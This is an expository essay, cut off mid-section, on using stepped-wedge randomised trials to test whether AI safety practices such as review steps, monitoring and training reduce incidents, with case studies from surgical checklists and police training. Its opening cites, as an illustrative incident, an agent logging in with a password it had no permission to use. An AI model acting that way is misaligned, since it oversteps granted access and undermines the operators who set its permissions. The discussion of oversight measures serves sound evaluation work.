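# Testing whether safety practices work as they are rolled out across AI teams and deployments

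## What it means for a safety practice to reduce incidents

Safety practices are procedures, tools or training that organisations adopt to reduce incidents when they build or deploy AI systems. An incident is an event in which an AI system or its operators cause harm or break a stated safety rule, whether or not anyone notices. For example, a chatbot might give a customer dangerous medical advice, or an agent might log in with a password it had no permission to use. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages.

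The three main kinds of safety practice are review, monitoring and training. In review, someone other than the proposer must approve an action before it takes effect, as when an engineer confirms an agent's request to alter a live database. Monitoring means checking the work during or after it, and a second model might read an agent's logs and alert staff to suspicious steps. Training teaches staff, for instance through a course on which permissions an agent should have. Reviewers can approve requests without reading them, and staff can leave alerts unread or forget a course within months. Monitoring also leads people to notice more incidents, which can make a useful tool look harmful.

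Companies adopt safety practices because they believe incidents will be rarer with them than without them, but they seldom test this. New practices usually reach teams one after another, so a company could test a practice by randomizing the order in which teams adopt it. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. No AI laboratory appears to have published such a trial of a safety practice, but hospitals have already debated whether a checklist for surgical teams works.

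### The outcome nobody sees

The number of incidents a safety practice prevents is the number a team would have had without it, over the same period and with the same staff, models and workload, minus the number it did have. In a hypothetical company, 12 teams are to adopt a review step for agent actions, and a team without the step has about 4 incidents a quarter. One of these teams had 6 incidents in the first quarter, adopted the step, and had 3 in the second. If it would have had 4 in the second quarter without the step, the step prevented one incident, not the three suggested by comparing the two quarters.

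$Y_2(1)$ is the number of incidents the team would have in the second quarter with the practice, and $Y_2(0)$ is the number it would have in that same quarter without it. The causal effect of the practice is the difference, $Y_2(1) - Y_2(0)$. Only one of these outcomes happens, so better record-keeping cannot recover the other.

A before-and-after figure puts the first quarter in place of the missing number, and a line of algebra shows what that costs:

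$$Y_2(1) - Y_1(0) = [Y_2(1) - Y_2(0)] + [Y_2(0) - Y_1(0)]$$

The first bracket is the causal effect of the practice, and the second is the drift, the change that would have happened without it. For the invented team, the observed change of −3 is the sum of an effect of −1 and a drift of −2, but the team can't work out this split from its own records.

Average effects over many teams are easier to estimate. Teams still without the practice in the second quarter can show what would have happened to the adopters without it, provided the two groups were alike to begin with. If managers choose who goes first, the groups probably differ, because keen teams volunteer and troubled teams get help early. A random order makes the groups alike on average. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of proposed standards for experiments on how access to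 AI affects human performance, applies the same reasoning to AI use. When an organisation takes up AI and its performance improves, keener staff or a simultaneous reorganisation could have caused the improvement.

### What else moves between before and after

Part of the second bracket is the background trend, the change in the incident rate over calendar time that would have happened without the practice. A new model version that makes fewer mistakes lowers the count for every team, and a review step introduced in the same quarter appears to have caused that drop. Incidents may also rise despite a review step that prevents many of them, if teams double the work they hand to agents.

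The before-and-after figure also includes the effects of other reforms. A company that has just had an embarrassing incident rarely makes only one change. It might add the review step, tighten permissions and send everyone on a course, and the figure then doesn't show how much each contributed.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average, because part of what made it unusual was luck. Suppose all 12 teams in the invented company have the same underlying rate of 4 incidents a quarter, and counts vary only by chance, following the Poisson distribution (the standard model for independent events at a constant rate). Each team then has about an 11% chance of 7 or more incidents in a quarter, and in about 75% of quarters at least one team will have that many. Teams with 7 or more incidents average 7.8 that quarter and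 4 the next, because their underlying rate is still 4. If management gave the review step to every such team, their incidents would fall by nearly half on average even if the step did nothing.

Real teams differ in their underlying incident rates, so a bad quarter is partly a sign of a riskier team. The fall afterwards is therefore smaller than this, but it does not disappear. The remedy is to set adoption dates without looking at recent incident counts. Most organisations don't do this when they respond to a bad month.

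### Eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, introduced in 2008, is what an AI team would call a review practice. It has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are checks, such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether antibiotics were given in the past hour. Others make the team talk, by having everyone give their name and role or by having the surgeon describe what might go wrong.

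*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 after, in eight hospitals from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%. Britain's National Health Service began a national checklist programme within weeks.

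The team used a pure before-and-after comparison and knew its risks. They had ruled out randomising operating rooms within a hospital because staff would have carried the checklist from one room to the next. They made a decent argument against a background trend as the explanation, since the whole study took less than a year, too short for a drift of that size, and a large American registry of surgical outcomes had shown no substantial change during 2007. Regression to the mean is not much of a worry either, because the hospitals were chosen for their geographic spread and not after a run of bad results.

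Other changes made at the same time are harder to dismiss. Before the checklist was introduced, each local investigator received a report on the deficiencies found at their hospital. Three hospitals switched to giving antibiotics in the operating room, and across all sites the share of patients who got antibiotics properly rose from 56% to 83%. A hospital could make that switch without a checklist, though it can also be counted as part of the checklist's effect. Another possible explanation is the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to work better when they know that someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that results did not depend on whether an observer was in the room, but conceded that the Hawthorne effect is hard to separate from the effect of a tool designed to make teams watch themselves.

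At one of the four hospitals in rich countries, staff carried out all six of the safety steps that the study measured for 94.1% of patients before the checklist was adopted and 94.2% afterwards. Complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, and deaths from 1.0% to none. The improvement may have come from the introductions and briefings, which nobody was able to measure, or from something unrelated to the checklist, and a before-and-after study can't show which.

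Other reforms made around the same time as a safety practice can account for much of a fall in incidents. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016), a review of the checklist literature, describes an American study in which complications fell from 23.9% to 15.9% after three sessions of team training, and then to 8.2% after the checklist was introduced. A hospital that had started both in the same month would have credited the checklist with the whole drop.

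### Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and hospitals across the province adopted one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked each hospital when it had started using the checklist and compared surgical outcomes in two three-month windows, one ending three months before that date and the other beginning three months after it. The windows included 109,341 and 106,370 operations at 101 hospitals. After adjustment for the mix of patients and operations, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications afterwards and three had significantly more; chance alone would produce two or three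 in each direction.

Atul Gawande, a surgeon who had helped to develop the checklist and co-wrote the eight-hospital study, objected at once. In *When checklists work and when they don't*, he argued that the study by Urbach and colleagues was too small to detect the 9% fall in deaths that it had measured, particularly since a fifth of the operations were on eyes, where almost nobody dies. Urbach and colleagues had maintained that a study of more than 200,000 operations could not be short of statistical power. The study was large enough to rule out a halving of deaths, but too small to establish a 9% fall. The estimated odds ratio for death (for events this rare, nearly the ratio of the two risks) was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so the data fit anything from a fall of about a fifth to a slight rise. For complications the interval ran from 0.90 to 1.03, which excludes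 the 36% fall found in the eight-hospital study. The eye operations explain little of the result, since deaths among patients who stayed in hospital went from 1.71% to 1.58%, a relative fall of about 8% that was not significant either.

A better objection is that the Ontario study may have ended too soon. Gawande pointed to a programme in American veterans' hospitals in which deaths took three months to begin falling and then kept falling for a year. If Ontario's hospitals were similar, the study caught only the start of the decline. Its later measurement window ran from the third month to the sixth, although some critics wrote as though measurements stopped at three months. The Ontario team got similar results with longer and shorter windows, which partly answers the objection but doesn't rule out effects that take a year or more to appear.

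The most serious dispute concerns whether surgical teams used the checklist at all. Hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% from then on, but these were the hospitals' own figures, published under their names. Gawande recalled that British hospitals had also reported near-universal use after a mandate, while observers in operating rooms saw staff follow the critical elements in just 9% of cases. Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient-safety research, took the same line in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015): the checklist is a means of getting a hierarchical operating room to work as a team, which takes training and support, and Ontario had simply told everyone to put it in. (Of the 101 hospitals, 97 did report some special intervention or educational programme, though nobody required formal team training.)

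In Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues' *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), the Ontario team replied that critics had found many faults in the rollout and had criticised a method that the favourable studies also used, but few had considered that the checklist might not work. This is a fair point, because if every disappointing result is blamed on poor implementation, no result can count against the practice. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring use independently and deciding beforehand what level of use would count as a proper test, which nobody had done in Ontario.

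The critics are also raising a different question more than rebutting the finding. A ministry that issues a mandate wants to know the mandate's overall effect, including when teams comply only on paper, and the Ontario figures are informative about that. They are less informative about what the checklist does when a team uses it seriously.

Ontario may also have had less room to improve. PSNet's *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, notes that Ontario's rates before the checklist were comparable to those in earlier studies after it. The comparison is loose, because the Ontario figures included day surgery and took complications from administrative records. Still, a practice that prevents careless mistakes will prevent few of them where people are already careful.

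### The willing and the compliant

In Urbach, Dimick and colleagues' *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), a published debate, Haynes and Gawande defended the checklist by citing two better-supported rollouts. In Scotland, deaths after surgery fell by 39% during a national safety programme built partly around the checklist. There was no such fall among patients admitted without an operation, which makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals a less likely explanation. In South Carolina, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in the hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training, and did not fall in the others.

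David Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick argued the other side, attributing such results to selection. South Carolina as a whole showed no effect on deaths, and hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme differ from the rest in ways that affect survival. Haynes and Gawande largely accepted that such studies may be selecting hospitals that are able to improve, but replied that even motivated teams need tools.

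A hospital in the Netherlands shows the problem most clearly. After it introduced the checklist, the odds of death fell only among patients whose checklist was fully completed. When staff did not do the checklist, the odds were 1.57 times those of patients treated before it was introduced. Neither of these last two groups had a completed checklist, so its absence can hardly explain the difference between them. More likely, staff skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are already in danger. Excluding the skipped cases from the "after" group would therefore improve that group's results even if the checklist had no effect.

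### Two Norwegian hospitals

In the remaining study, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals, one specialty every three to four weeks, in an order chosen by drawing lots. The trial ran for ten months in 2009 and 2010. Specialties still waiting for the checklist were the comparison for those that had it, so a change that affected every operating room would show up in both groups.

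Complications occurred in 19.9% of the 2,212 operations before the checklist and in 11.5% of those after it. Deaths went from 1.6% to 1.0%, a change that was not statistically significant. Deaths fell from 1.9% to 0.2% at the smaller hospital but barely changed at the larger one.

The 11.5% complication rate covers only the 2,263 operations in which staff completed all three parts of the checklist. The main analysis leaves out another 820 operations that took place after a specialty had adopted the checklist but in which staff completed it partly or not at all. Urbach and Dimick objected that this breaks the intention-to-treat principle, which counts every case by what it was assigned, not what it received. The Dutch data show why that matters. The Norwegian team's reply, *Re: Is WHO’s surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, points out that their paper also gives the intention-to-treat result,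 which is 12.4% across all 3,083 operations. That is a drop of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the compliant cases alone. These figures imply a complication rate of about 15% in the omitted operations. Leaving them out overstated the drop by about one percentage point, but the rate still fell when they were included.

The reply does not cover the adjusted analysis, which exists only for the compliant operations. The adjustment matters because the mix of surgery changed during the trial. Orthopaedic operations, which led to complications far less often than heart and chest surgery, made up 33% of the control cases and 55% of the checklist cases. After adjustment for specialty, patient risk and calendar time, the odds of a complication were 2.01 times as high without the checklist (95% interval 1.40 to 2.88). The paper's headline ratio of 1.95, which has a narrower interval, comes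 from a model that omits calendar time. Complications declined over the ten months, but no separate time trend remained once the model included the checklist, which is some reassurance that the checklist's apparent effect was not just part of a broader decline.

The study has two remaining weaknesses. The first is the lack of blinding, which Urbach and Dimick criticized. Surgeons and ward doctors assigned the codes that defined a complication, and some of them must have known that the checklist was in use. Haugen and colleagues had kept the study's outcomes from the clinicians and masked the assistants who processed the data, which helps. The second weakness is size. Although the study included thousands of patients, it randomized only the order in which five specialties introduced the checklist. The team also did not calculate how similar operations within a specialty are, so the real uncertainty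 is wider than the published intervals.

### Reading the three studies together

The evidence that the checklist prevents complications comes mostly from the Norwegian trial. The eight-hospital study agrees with it but would be weak evidence alone. It is much less certain that the checklist saves lives. Only the eight-hospital study found a significant fall in deaths. Ontario's figures rule out a fall of that size in the first six months under a mandate, and Norway's are too imprecise to settle the question. A second randomised trial, of 700 patients in an Indian hospital, adds to the uncertainty because deaths fell from 10% to 5.7% while the overall complication rate did not change significantly. De Jager and colleagues point out that bleeding was the only outcome that improved significantly in both randomised trials. Of the 25 studies in their review, only four had a control group observed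 over the same period, and complications fell significantly in ten of the 20 studies that counted them.

The studies also tested different things under one name. In the eight hospitals, "the checklist" meant a list together with feedback on local failings, visits from the investigators and a management that had agreed to support it. In Norway, it came with standardised lectures. In Ontario, it meant whatever each hospital did once the ministry began publishing its compliance. None of the three studies separates the list from what came with it, and *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a later systematic review, found little published work on how teams complete it. The invented company faces the same ambiguity with its review step. An approval button that simply appears on engineers' screens is a different practice from the same button introduced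 with an afternoon of instruction and a manager who asks about refusals. The company has to decide which practice it is testing before the first team adopts it.

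## The stepped-wedge design and how it differs from other rollouts

Once the invented company has decided what its review step includes, it can learn from some teams getting the step later than others. In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster starts without the practice, adopts it at a randomly assigned time and then keeps it. A cluster is the unit that receives the practice as a whole, in this case a team, and clusters that adopt at the same time make up a sequence. *Reporting of stepped wedge cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Taljaard and McKenzie, 2018), the reporting standard for medical trials of this kind, defines the design by the random assignment of clusters to sequences. A staggered rollout without random assignment is therefore not a stepped-wedge trial, even if its schedule looks the same.

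The invented company draws lots to sort its 12 teams into four sequences of three. Nobody has the review step in the first quarter, and one sequence adopts it at the start of each later quarter:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 (3 teams) | without | with | with | with | with |
| Sequence 2 (3 teams) | without | without | with | with | with |
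| Sequence 3 (3 teams) | without | without | without | with | with |
| Sequence 4 (3 teams) | without | without | without | without | with |

### Two comparisons in one table

The table has 60 team-quarters, 30 without the step and 30 with it. Those without the step fall on average in quarter 2 and those with it in quarter 4, so if we simply compared the two groups' average results, anything else that changed over those six months would look like an effect of the step. *Design, rationale and analysis plan for the Stand Up for Health trial*, the plan for a test of a workplace health programme in 11 contact centres, calls time "a confounder by design" for this reason.

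*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) describes two better comparisons, named after directions in the table. The vertical one compares teams that have the step with teams still waiting for it in the same quarter. In quarter 2 that means three teams with the step and nine without it, in quarter 3 six and six, and in quarter 4 nine and three. The horizontal one compares each team's quarters with the step to its earlier quarters without it.

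Suppose the step prevents one incident per team per quarter in the invented company, but incidents are also falling by 0.5 per team each quarter because newer models make fewer mistakes. Waiting teams then average 4 incidents in quarter 1, 3.5 in quarter 2, 3 in quarter 3 and 2.5 in quarter 4, and adopters average one fewer than waiting teams in the same quarter. The vertical comparison correctly gives one incident prevented in each of the three quarters where it can be made. The horizontal comparison wrongly gives 2.25. A team in sequence 1, for example, goes from 4 incidents before adoption to an average of 1.75 afterwards. The error is the same for every sequence, because a team's quarters with the step come on average 2.5 quarters after its quarters without it, and the background trend removes 1.25 incidents in that time.

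The horizontal comparison is still useful, because it cancels out lasting differences between teams. A team whose agents handle payments may have more incidents every quarter than one whose agents write documentation, and when only three teams stand on one side of a vertical comparison, one such team can swing the result. Most analyses therefore combine the two. The standard model comes from Hussey and Hughes (2007), in *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*:

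$$\mu_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \theta X_{ij}$$

In the invented example, $\mu_{ij}$ is the expected number of incidents in team $i$ in quarter $j$, and $\mu$ is the overall level. $\alpha_i$ is how much team $i$ usually differs from that level, and $\beta_j$ is the change that all teams share in quarter $j$. $X_{ij}$ is 1 if the team has the step and 0 if it doesn't, so $\theta$ is the effect of the step. If an analyst leaves out the $\beta_j$ terms, the estimate of $\theta$ includes the background trend, as the horizontal comparison did. This constant-effect model assumes that the step has its full effect at once and keeps it. Hargreaves and colleagues relay a suggestion that researchers also report the vertical comparison by itself, since it relies directly on the random order.

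### Origins

The name comes from the Gambia Hepatitis Study, which began in 1986. The Gambia lacked the money and logistics to start vaccinating every newborn against hepatitis B at once, so its 17 vaccination teams began giving the vaccine one after another, in random order, at intervals of 10 to 12 weeks. The study covered about 125,000 infants. Its main outcome was liver cancer, which usually takes decades to develop, so the researchers had to keep following the children long after the last team had started.

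In *The stepped wedge trial design*, Brown and Lilford (2006) searched for other examples and found only 12 studies or plans for studies, no two of which used the same method of analysis. They also described a missed opportunity to use the design with Sure Start, a British programme for young children and their families in deprived areas. The education department wouldn't let researchers choose at random which areas received the programme, because it thought it unacceptable to help some and not others. The programme then reached its areas in six waves between 1999 and 2003. Assigning areas to the waves at random would have given the £20 million evaluation a randomised comparison without leaving any of them out.

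Hussey and Hughes developed their model for a trial with the same layout as the invented example. Washington state was introducing a scheme in which patients with chlamydia or gonorrhoea receive drugs to pass on to their sexual partners. Twenty-four county health districts were to start the scheme in four groups of six, at six-month intervals. An earlier trial had shown that the scheme helped individual patients, and the county trial was to measure its effect on infection rates in the wider population.

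Researchers have since used the design beyond vaccines. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* uses a trial of staff training in which the clusters were 10 midwifery teams, about as many teams as the invented company has. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* reviews 85 study reports from that region alone.

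### Rollouts that resemble it

In a parallel cluster trial, the invented company would give the review step to six randomly chosen teams at the start and leave the other six without it until the end. Both groups are observed over the same quarters, so comparing them removes the background trend without any modelling. But half the teams must adopt the step at once, which is awkward if the company's trainers can only handle three teams a quarter, and the other half must go without it for the whole study. Which design is more precise depends partly on how much the teams differ from one another.

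In a crossover trial, some clusters start with a practice and later lose it, while others do the reverse. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a reporting standard, excludes stepped wedges because their clusters only ever switch in one direction. Switching back works for practices with no lasting effect. The invented company could hide the approval screen for a quarter, but engineers who had learned which requests to refuse would still know. Crossover trials often include a washout period between conditions so that the effects of the first can fade, but that doesn't help much when people remember what they learned.

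Software engineers might mistake a staggered rollout for a canary release, in which a company gives a change to a small share of its users or systems and extends it only if nothing breaks. A canary release is a sensible way to catch obvious damage but a poor way to measure a benefit, because the decision to continue depends on the outcome. Suppose three teams in the invented company try a review step that does nothing, and the company extends it only if they have no more than their usual 12 incidents between them in the first quarter. If counts follow the Poisson distribution, the useless step passes about 58% of the time. In the rollouts that go ahead, the three teams average 9.6 incidents between them, a fall of 20% that appears only because the company halted the unlucky rollouts.

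A stepped-wedge trial avoids this by fixing every adoption date in advance. It can still have a rule for stopping if the practice does harm, as long as the company writes the rule down first and accounts for it in the analysis.

The hardest case to recognise is a rollout in an order that managers chose. Its table of sequences and quarters could be identical to the one above. The only difference is how teams were assigned to their rows, which the data alone don't show.

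### What a random order buys

Random timing is the condition that every ordering of the clusters was equally likely. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, state it as a probability. If $N_g$ of the $N$ clusters adopt on date $g$, then every possible allocation of clusters to dates has probability

$$\frac{\prod_g N_g!}{N!}$$

For the invented company this is $(3!)^4/12!$, or one in 369,600. Random timing makes the sequences alike on average in everything, including how fast they were already improving. A particular draw can still be uneven. For example, the three riskiest teams have a 1 in 220 chance of all going first. A properly calculated margin of error accounts for this kind of chance imbalance.

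Most studies of staggered rollouts outside medicine rely on a weaker assumption, parallel trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) defines it for this setting as the assumption that the average outcomes of all adoption groups would have moved in parallel if nobody had adopted. The groups can start at different levels. Researchers can then subtract the change in the waiting group from the change in the adopting group, a method known as difference-in-differences.

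If volunteers go first, the timing is no longer random, and the parallel-trends assumption may also fail. Suppose the three keenest teams in the invented company average 2.5 incidents a quarter, the other nine average 4.5, and the review step has no effect. If the keen teams go first, they will have two fewer incidents than the waiting teams in quarter 2, and the step will appear to work. Difference-in-differences correctly estimates zero, because neither group has changed since quarter 1. But keen teams are often improving already. If the volunteers were cutting their incidents by 0.5 a quarter through their own efforts while the other teams stayed the same, the difference-in-differences estimate would wrongly include that improvement as an effect of the step.

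Putting the riskiest teams first can make a good practice look harmful. Say three teams have 7 incidents a quarter, the other nine have 3, and the practice prevents one incident a quarter in each team that adopts it. If the risky teams go first, they each have 6 incidents in quarter 2, while the teams still waiting have 3. Difference-in-differences also fixes this, but only while nothing else changes. Suppose a new model version arrives in quarter 2 and cuts every team's incidents by a fifth. Even without the practice, incidents would fall by 1.4 in each risky team and by 0.6 in each of the others, so the practice's estimated benefit would include 0.8 incidents per team that the new model prevented. The trends are parallel in percentages but not in counts. Roth and Sant'Anna point out that, unless timing is random, whether trends are parallel usually depends on the choice of scale. If managers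 choose the riskiest teams by their latest quarter, regression to the mean will also make the practice look more effective than it is.

### Teams that know what is coming

Besides a random order, the analysis also requires no anticipation, meaning that a cluster's incidents before it adopts the practice must not depend on when it will adopt it. Randomising the order does not guarantee this, because teams can still change their behaviour before their turn. Engineers who know that reviewers will be looking at their agents' requests from April might become more careful in March, or they might hurry risky changes through while nobody is checking.

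Either reaction distorts the comparison, because the analysis treats the quarter before adoption as an ordinary quarter without the step. In the invented trial, three of the nine waiting teams are one quarter from adoption in quarter 2. In quarter 3 it is three of six, and in quarter 4 it is all three. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Anticipation Effect in Stepped Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials*, calculated how far this shifts the constant-effect model's estimate when clusters react one period early:

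$$E(\hat\theta) = \theta - \frac{6(1+\phi Q)}{(Q+1)(2+\phi Q)}\,\gamma$$

Here $\theta$ is the true effect of the practice, $\gamma$ is the effect of anticipating it, $Q$ is the number of sequences, and $\phi$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a cluster's average results in different periods. With four sequences and $\phi = 0.5$, the fraction equals 0.9. Suppose the practice prevents one incident a quarter, and teams' caution before it starts prevents half an incident a quarter. The trial's estimate will then average 0.55 incidents prevented per quarter. If teams instead rush changes through before it starts and cause half an extra incident a quarter, the estimate will average 1.45.

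The usual remedy, which Wang and colleagues endorse, is to tell clusters their dates only shortly before they start. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* notes that clusters may want to know earlier so that they can prepare, and a team that has to free up engineers to act as reviewers could reasonably ask for some notice. Analysts can also add a term for anticipation to the model, but Wang and colleagues found that this made the estimate worse in examples where the practice's effect built up over time and there was no anticipation.

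*A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) instead sets limits on how badly each assumption could fail and works out what can still be concluded. For staggered rollouts, however, it compares each group of adopters with units that never adopt, and a completed stepped wedge has no such units.

### Teams that miss their date

Real teams also depart from the schedule. In the invented company, a team due to adopt in quarter 3 might postpone until quarter 4 because of a troubled product launch. Another team, not due until quarter 5, might adopt in quarter 3 after a frightening incident. Under intention-to-treat, the principle in dispute in the Norwegian checklist trial, the company analyses both teams by their assigned dates. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* gives the same rule for medical trials.

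Counting teams by their schedule is better than counting them by what they actually did, even though it counts some teams as having a review step they don't have. Troubled launches are equally likely among teams scheduled to adopt the step and teams scheduled to wait. If troubled teams postpone the step and the company counts them as "without", their problems are always attributed to the group without the step, and even a useless step looks good. If risky teams adopt the step ahead of schedule, counting them as having it can bias the result the other way.

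Intention-to-treat dilutes the effect when teams depart from the schedule. If one of the six teams due to have the step in quarter 3 is late and one of the six waiting teams is early, five-sixths of the first group and one-sixth of the second have it. A step that prevents one incident per team will then appear to prevent two-thirds of one. This underestimates what the step does for a team that uses it, but is a fair estimate of what a company gets by scheduling it.

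A company that also records the actual dates can try to estimate both. *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance* (2025) develops a method for this and applies it to a trial in which hospitals, one at a time, made a palliative care order the default. A default order does not guarantee that a patient receives palliative care, just as the invented company can randomise when the approval screen appears but not whether reviewers read it. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a set of consensus guidelines, classes a late start in a stepped-wedge trial as a departure from the assigned treatment, so the company should decide in advance how to handle teams that start late.

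### Avon and Somerset

*The Impact of Training on Use of Force by Police* (Sanders, Bancroft and colleagues, 2024) describes its study of Avon and Somerset Police, in south-west England, as a stepped-wedge randomised trial. The force was replacing its old safety training, based on repetitive drills, with a two-day course from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Officers role-played five situations, including a street fight and a stop and search, with a "member of the public" whose level of resistance changed each time. From September 2021, 1,843 frontline officers took the course over 52 weeks, about 35 a week. Including 48 weeks of earlier records, the study had 184,300 officer-weeks to analyse.

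In an average week of the trial, 11.2% of officers who had not yet taken the course used force at least once. The share was 0.90 to 1.23 percentage points lower among officers who had taken it, a relative reduction of 8.0% to 10.9%, depending mainly on how the analysis handled calendar time. The 10.9% estimate comes from a model that adjusts for the week of the year and for the year, which removes seasonal patterns but only part of a gradual trend. The 8.0% estimate comes from a model with a separate term for each week of the study, as in Hussey and Hughes. Sanders and colleagues consider the analysis behind the larger estimate their most robust, but the smaller estimate is safer to use. Its standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 13%.

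The rollout has the shape of a stepped wedge, with each officer as a cluster of one, but the order was not random. Officers took the course when their previous annual training expired. Sanders and colleagues argue that the order was as good as random because an expiry date has nothing to do with how much force an officer uses. But when they checked the earlier records, they found that officers who trained later had been slightly less likely to use force beforehand. The difference was statistically significant but tiny (less than "one percent of one percent", by their account), and their analysis removes any constant difference between officers.

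This answers the worry about levels reasonably well, but it doesn't deal with trends. Officers who joined the force together may well have expiry dates close together, and new officers may come to use less force as they gain experience or move to other duties. Sanders and colleagues had no demographic data on the officers, so they were limited in what they could check. They reran the analysis with 100 random reshufflings of the training dates, and the result remained significant at the 1% level. But that test assumes every order was equally likely, which is what is in doubt.

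Using expiry dates also makes the result harder to interpret. Officers who had just taken the new course had also just had a refresher, while those still waiting had last trained months earlier, under the old system. If any refresher makes officers more restrained for a while, the old drills might have produced part of the same drop. The study compares taking the new course now with taking it later, so it can't show that the new course is better than the old one.

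Spillover, where one cluster's adoption affects another's incidents, is a concern when trained and untrained officers work together. Sanders and colleagues looked for it by testing whether untrained officers used less force as the share of trained colleagues rose. They estimated a reduction of a third of a percentage point, with a p-value of 0.96, and described this as consistent with no spillover. But those figures imply a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 13 points in either direction. Only 11.2% of officers were using force to begin with, so the result can't rule out a large effect. The test was unlikely to detect spillover because the share of trained officers rises for everyone at once, which makes its effect hard to tell apart from a background trend. Still, if untrained officers were picking up restraint from their colleagues, the course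 would look less effective than it was, so this is not much of a reason to doubt the drop in use of force.

A more worrying problem is that officers recorded the outcome themselves. They have to fill in a form whenever they use force, from handcuffing someone who cooperates to firing a Taser, and they knew whether they had taken the course. A course about using force only when necessary might make an officer less willing to report a borderline case, or more scrupulous about doing so. The results are somewhat reassuring, because minor uses of force would be the easiest to omit, yet compliant handcuffing did not fall significantly, while physical force fell by 14%. Recorded injuries to the public fell by about a third, though officers reported those too. Officers also don't seem to have simply avoided confrontation, since arrests in the area rose by 4.4% during the pilot.

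The data also do not show whether officers attended in their assigned week. Sanders and colleagues analyzed officers by their assigned week (intention-to-treat) and relied on the force's report that most had attended as assigned.

The study is good evidence that recorded use of force fell by several per cent after officers took the course. It is weaker evidence about the course's content, and it provides little evidence of how long the effect lasts, because by the end no untrained officers were left for comparison. The College of Policing's *New public and personal safety training introduced* (2024) suggested that there could be tens of thousands fewer incidents if the training worked as well across the country. That is a large extrapolation from one force, which Sanders and colleagues acknowledge is relatively small and homogeneous.

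Chicago's police did randomise the dates of a training course in procedural justice, which means treating people fairly when exercising authority. The original study found large falls in complaints and in use of force. Roth and Sant'Anna then discovered a statistical error that had inflated both results. In their own analysis, the effect on complaints was not significant and the effect on use of force was borderline. Randomising the order doesn't prevent later mistakes, but it does remove the kind of doubt that remains about the Avon and Somerset results. Avon and Somerset could have removed some of that doubt with little effort. Officers whose training expired in the same month had to retrain at around the same time, but lots could have been drawn to decide who went in which week. Sanders and colleagues could then have checked their other estimates against a properly randomised comparison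 over a few weeks.

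## Choosing what to randomise: teams, deployments or single actions

Because Avon and Somerset Police retrained officers one at a time, restraint could have spread from trained officers to their untrained colleagues. The invented company could likewise give the review step to one engineer at a time, or to a whole product at once. The unit it chooses determines how many units it can randomise and how easily the effects of the practice spread between them.

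| Unit | A practice that suits it | How its effects could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | A course on agent permissions | Teammates copy each other's habits |
| Team | A review step for agent actions | Teams share code, staff and reviewers |
| Product | A tool that monitors the product's logs | An alert leads to a fix in a component that other products use |
| Customer deployment | Tighter default permissions | Support staff recommend the same settings to other customers |
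| Agent session (one run, from task to finish) | Stricter instructions for the agent | Sessions change the same database |
| Single agent action | A check before the action takes effect | A refusal alters what the agent does next |

Randomising engineers rather than teams gives the invented company a fairer split, because it can compare people within the same team, but it doesn't provide more incidents to study. Without the step, the 12 teams have about 48 incidents a quarter in total, however the company divides them up. Engineers without the step may also pick up some of its benefit from teammates who have it. If they pick up 30%, the comparison shows only 70% of the effect. The data needed to detect an effect grow with the inverse square of its size, so the company needs about twice as many incidents. If they pick up 60%, it needs more than six times as many.

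The usual advice, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* repeats, is to choose the unit of randomisation according to how people influence each other. This is why Haynes and colleagues refused to randomise operating rooms within a hospital. In most companies, though, some influence will cross whatever boundary is chosen. *Embracing Spillover* (2026), a paper on trials whose clusters affect their neighbours, points out that this may be tolerable if the spillover is modest and the average effect is what matters, because an ordinary cluster trial then has a lower overall error than a design that also tries to estimate the spillover.

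### Four ways the review step could spread

A company deciding whether to adopt a practice everywhere wants to know its total effect. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, define this as the average difference between outcomes when every unit has the treatment and when none does:

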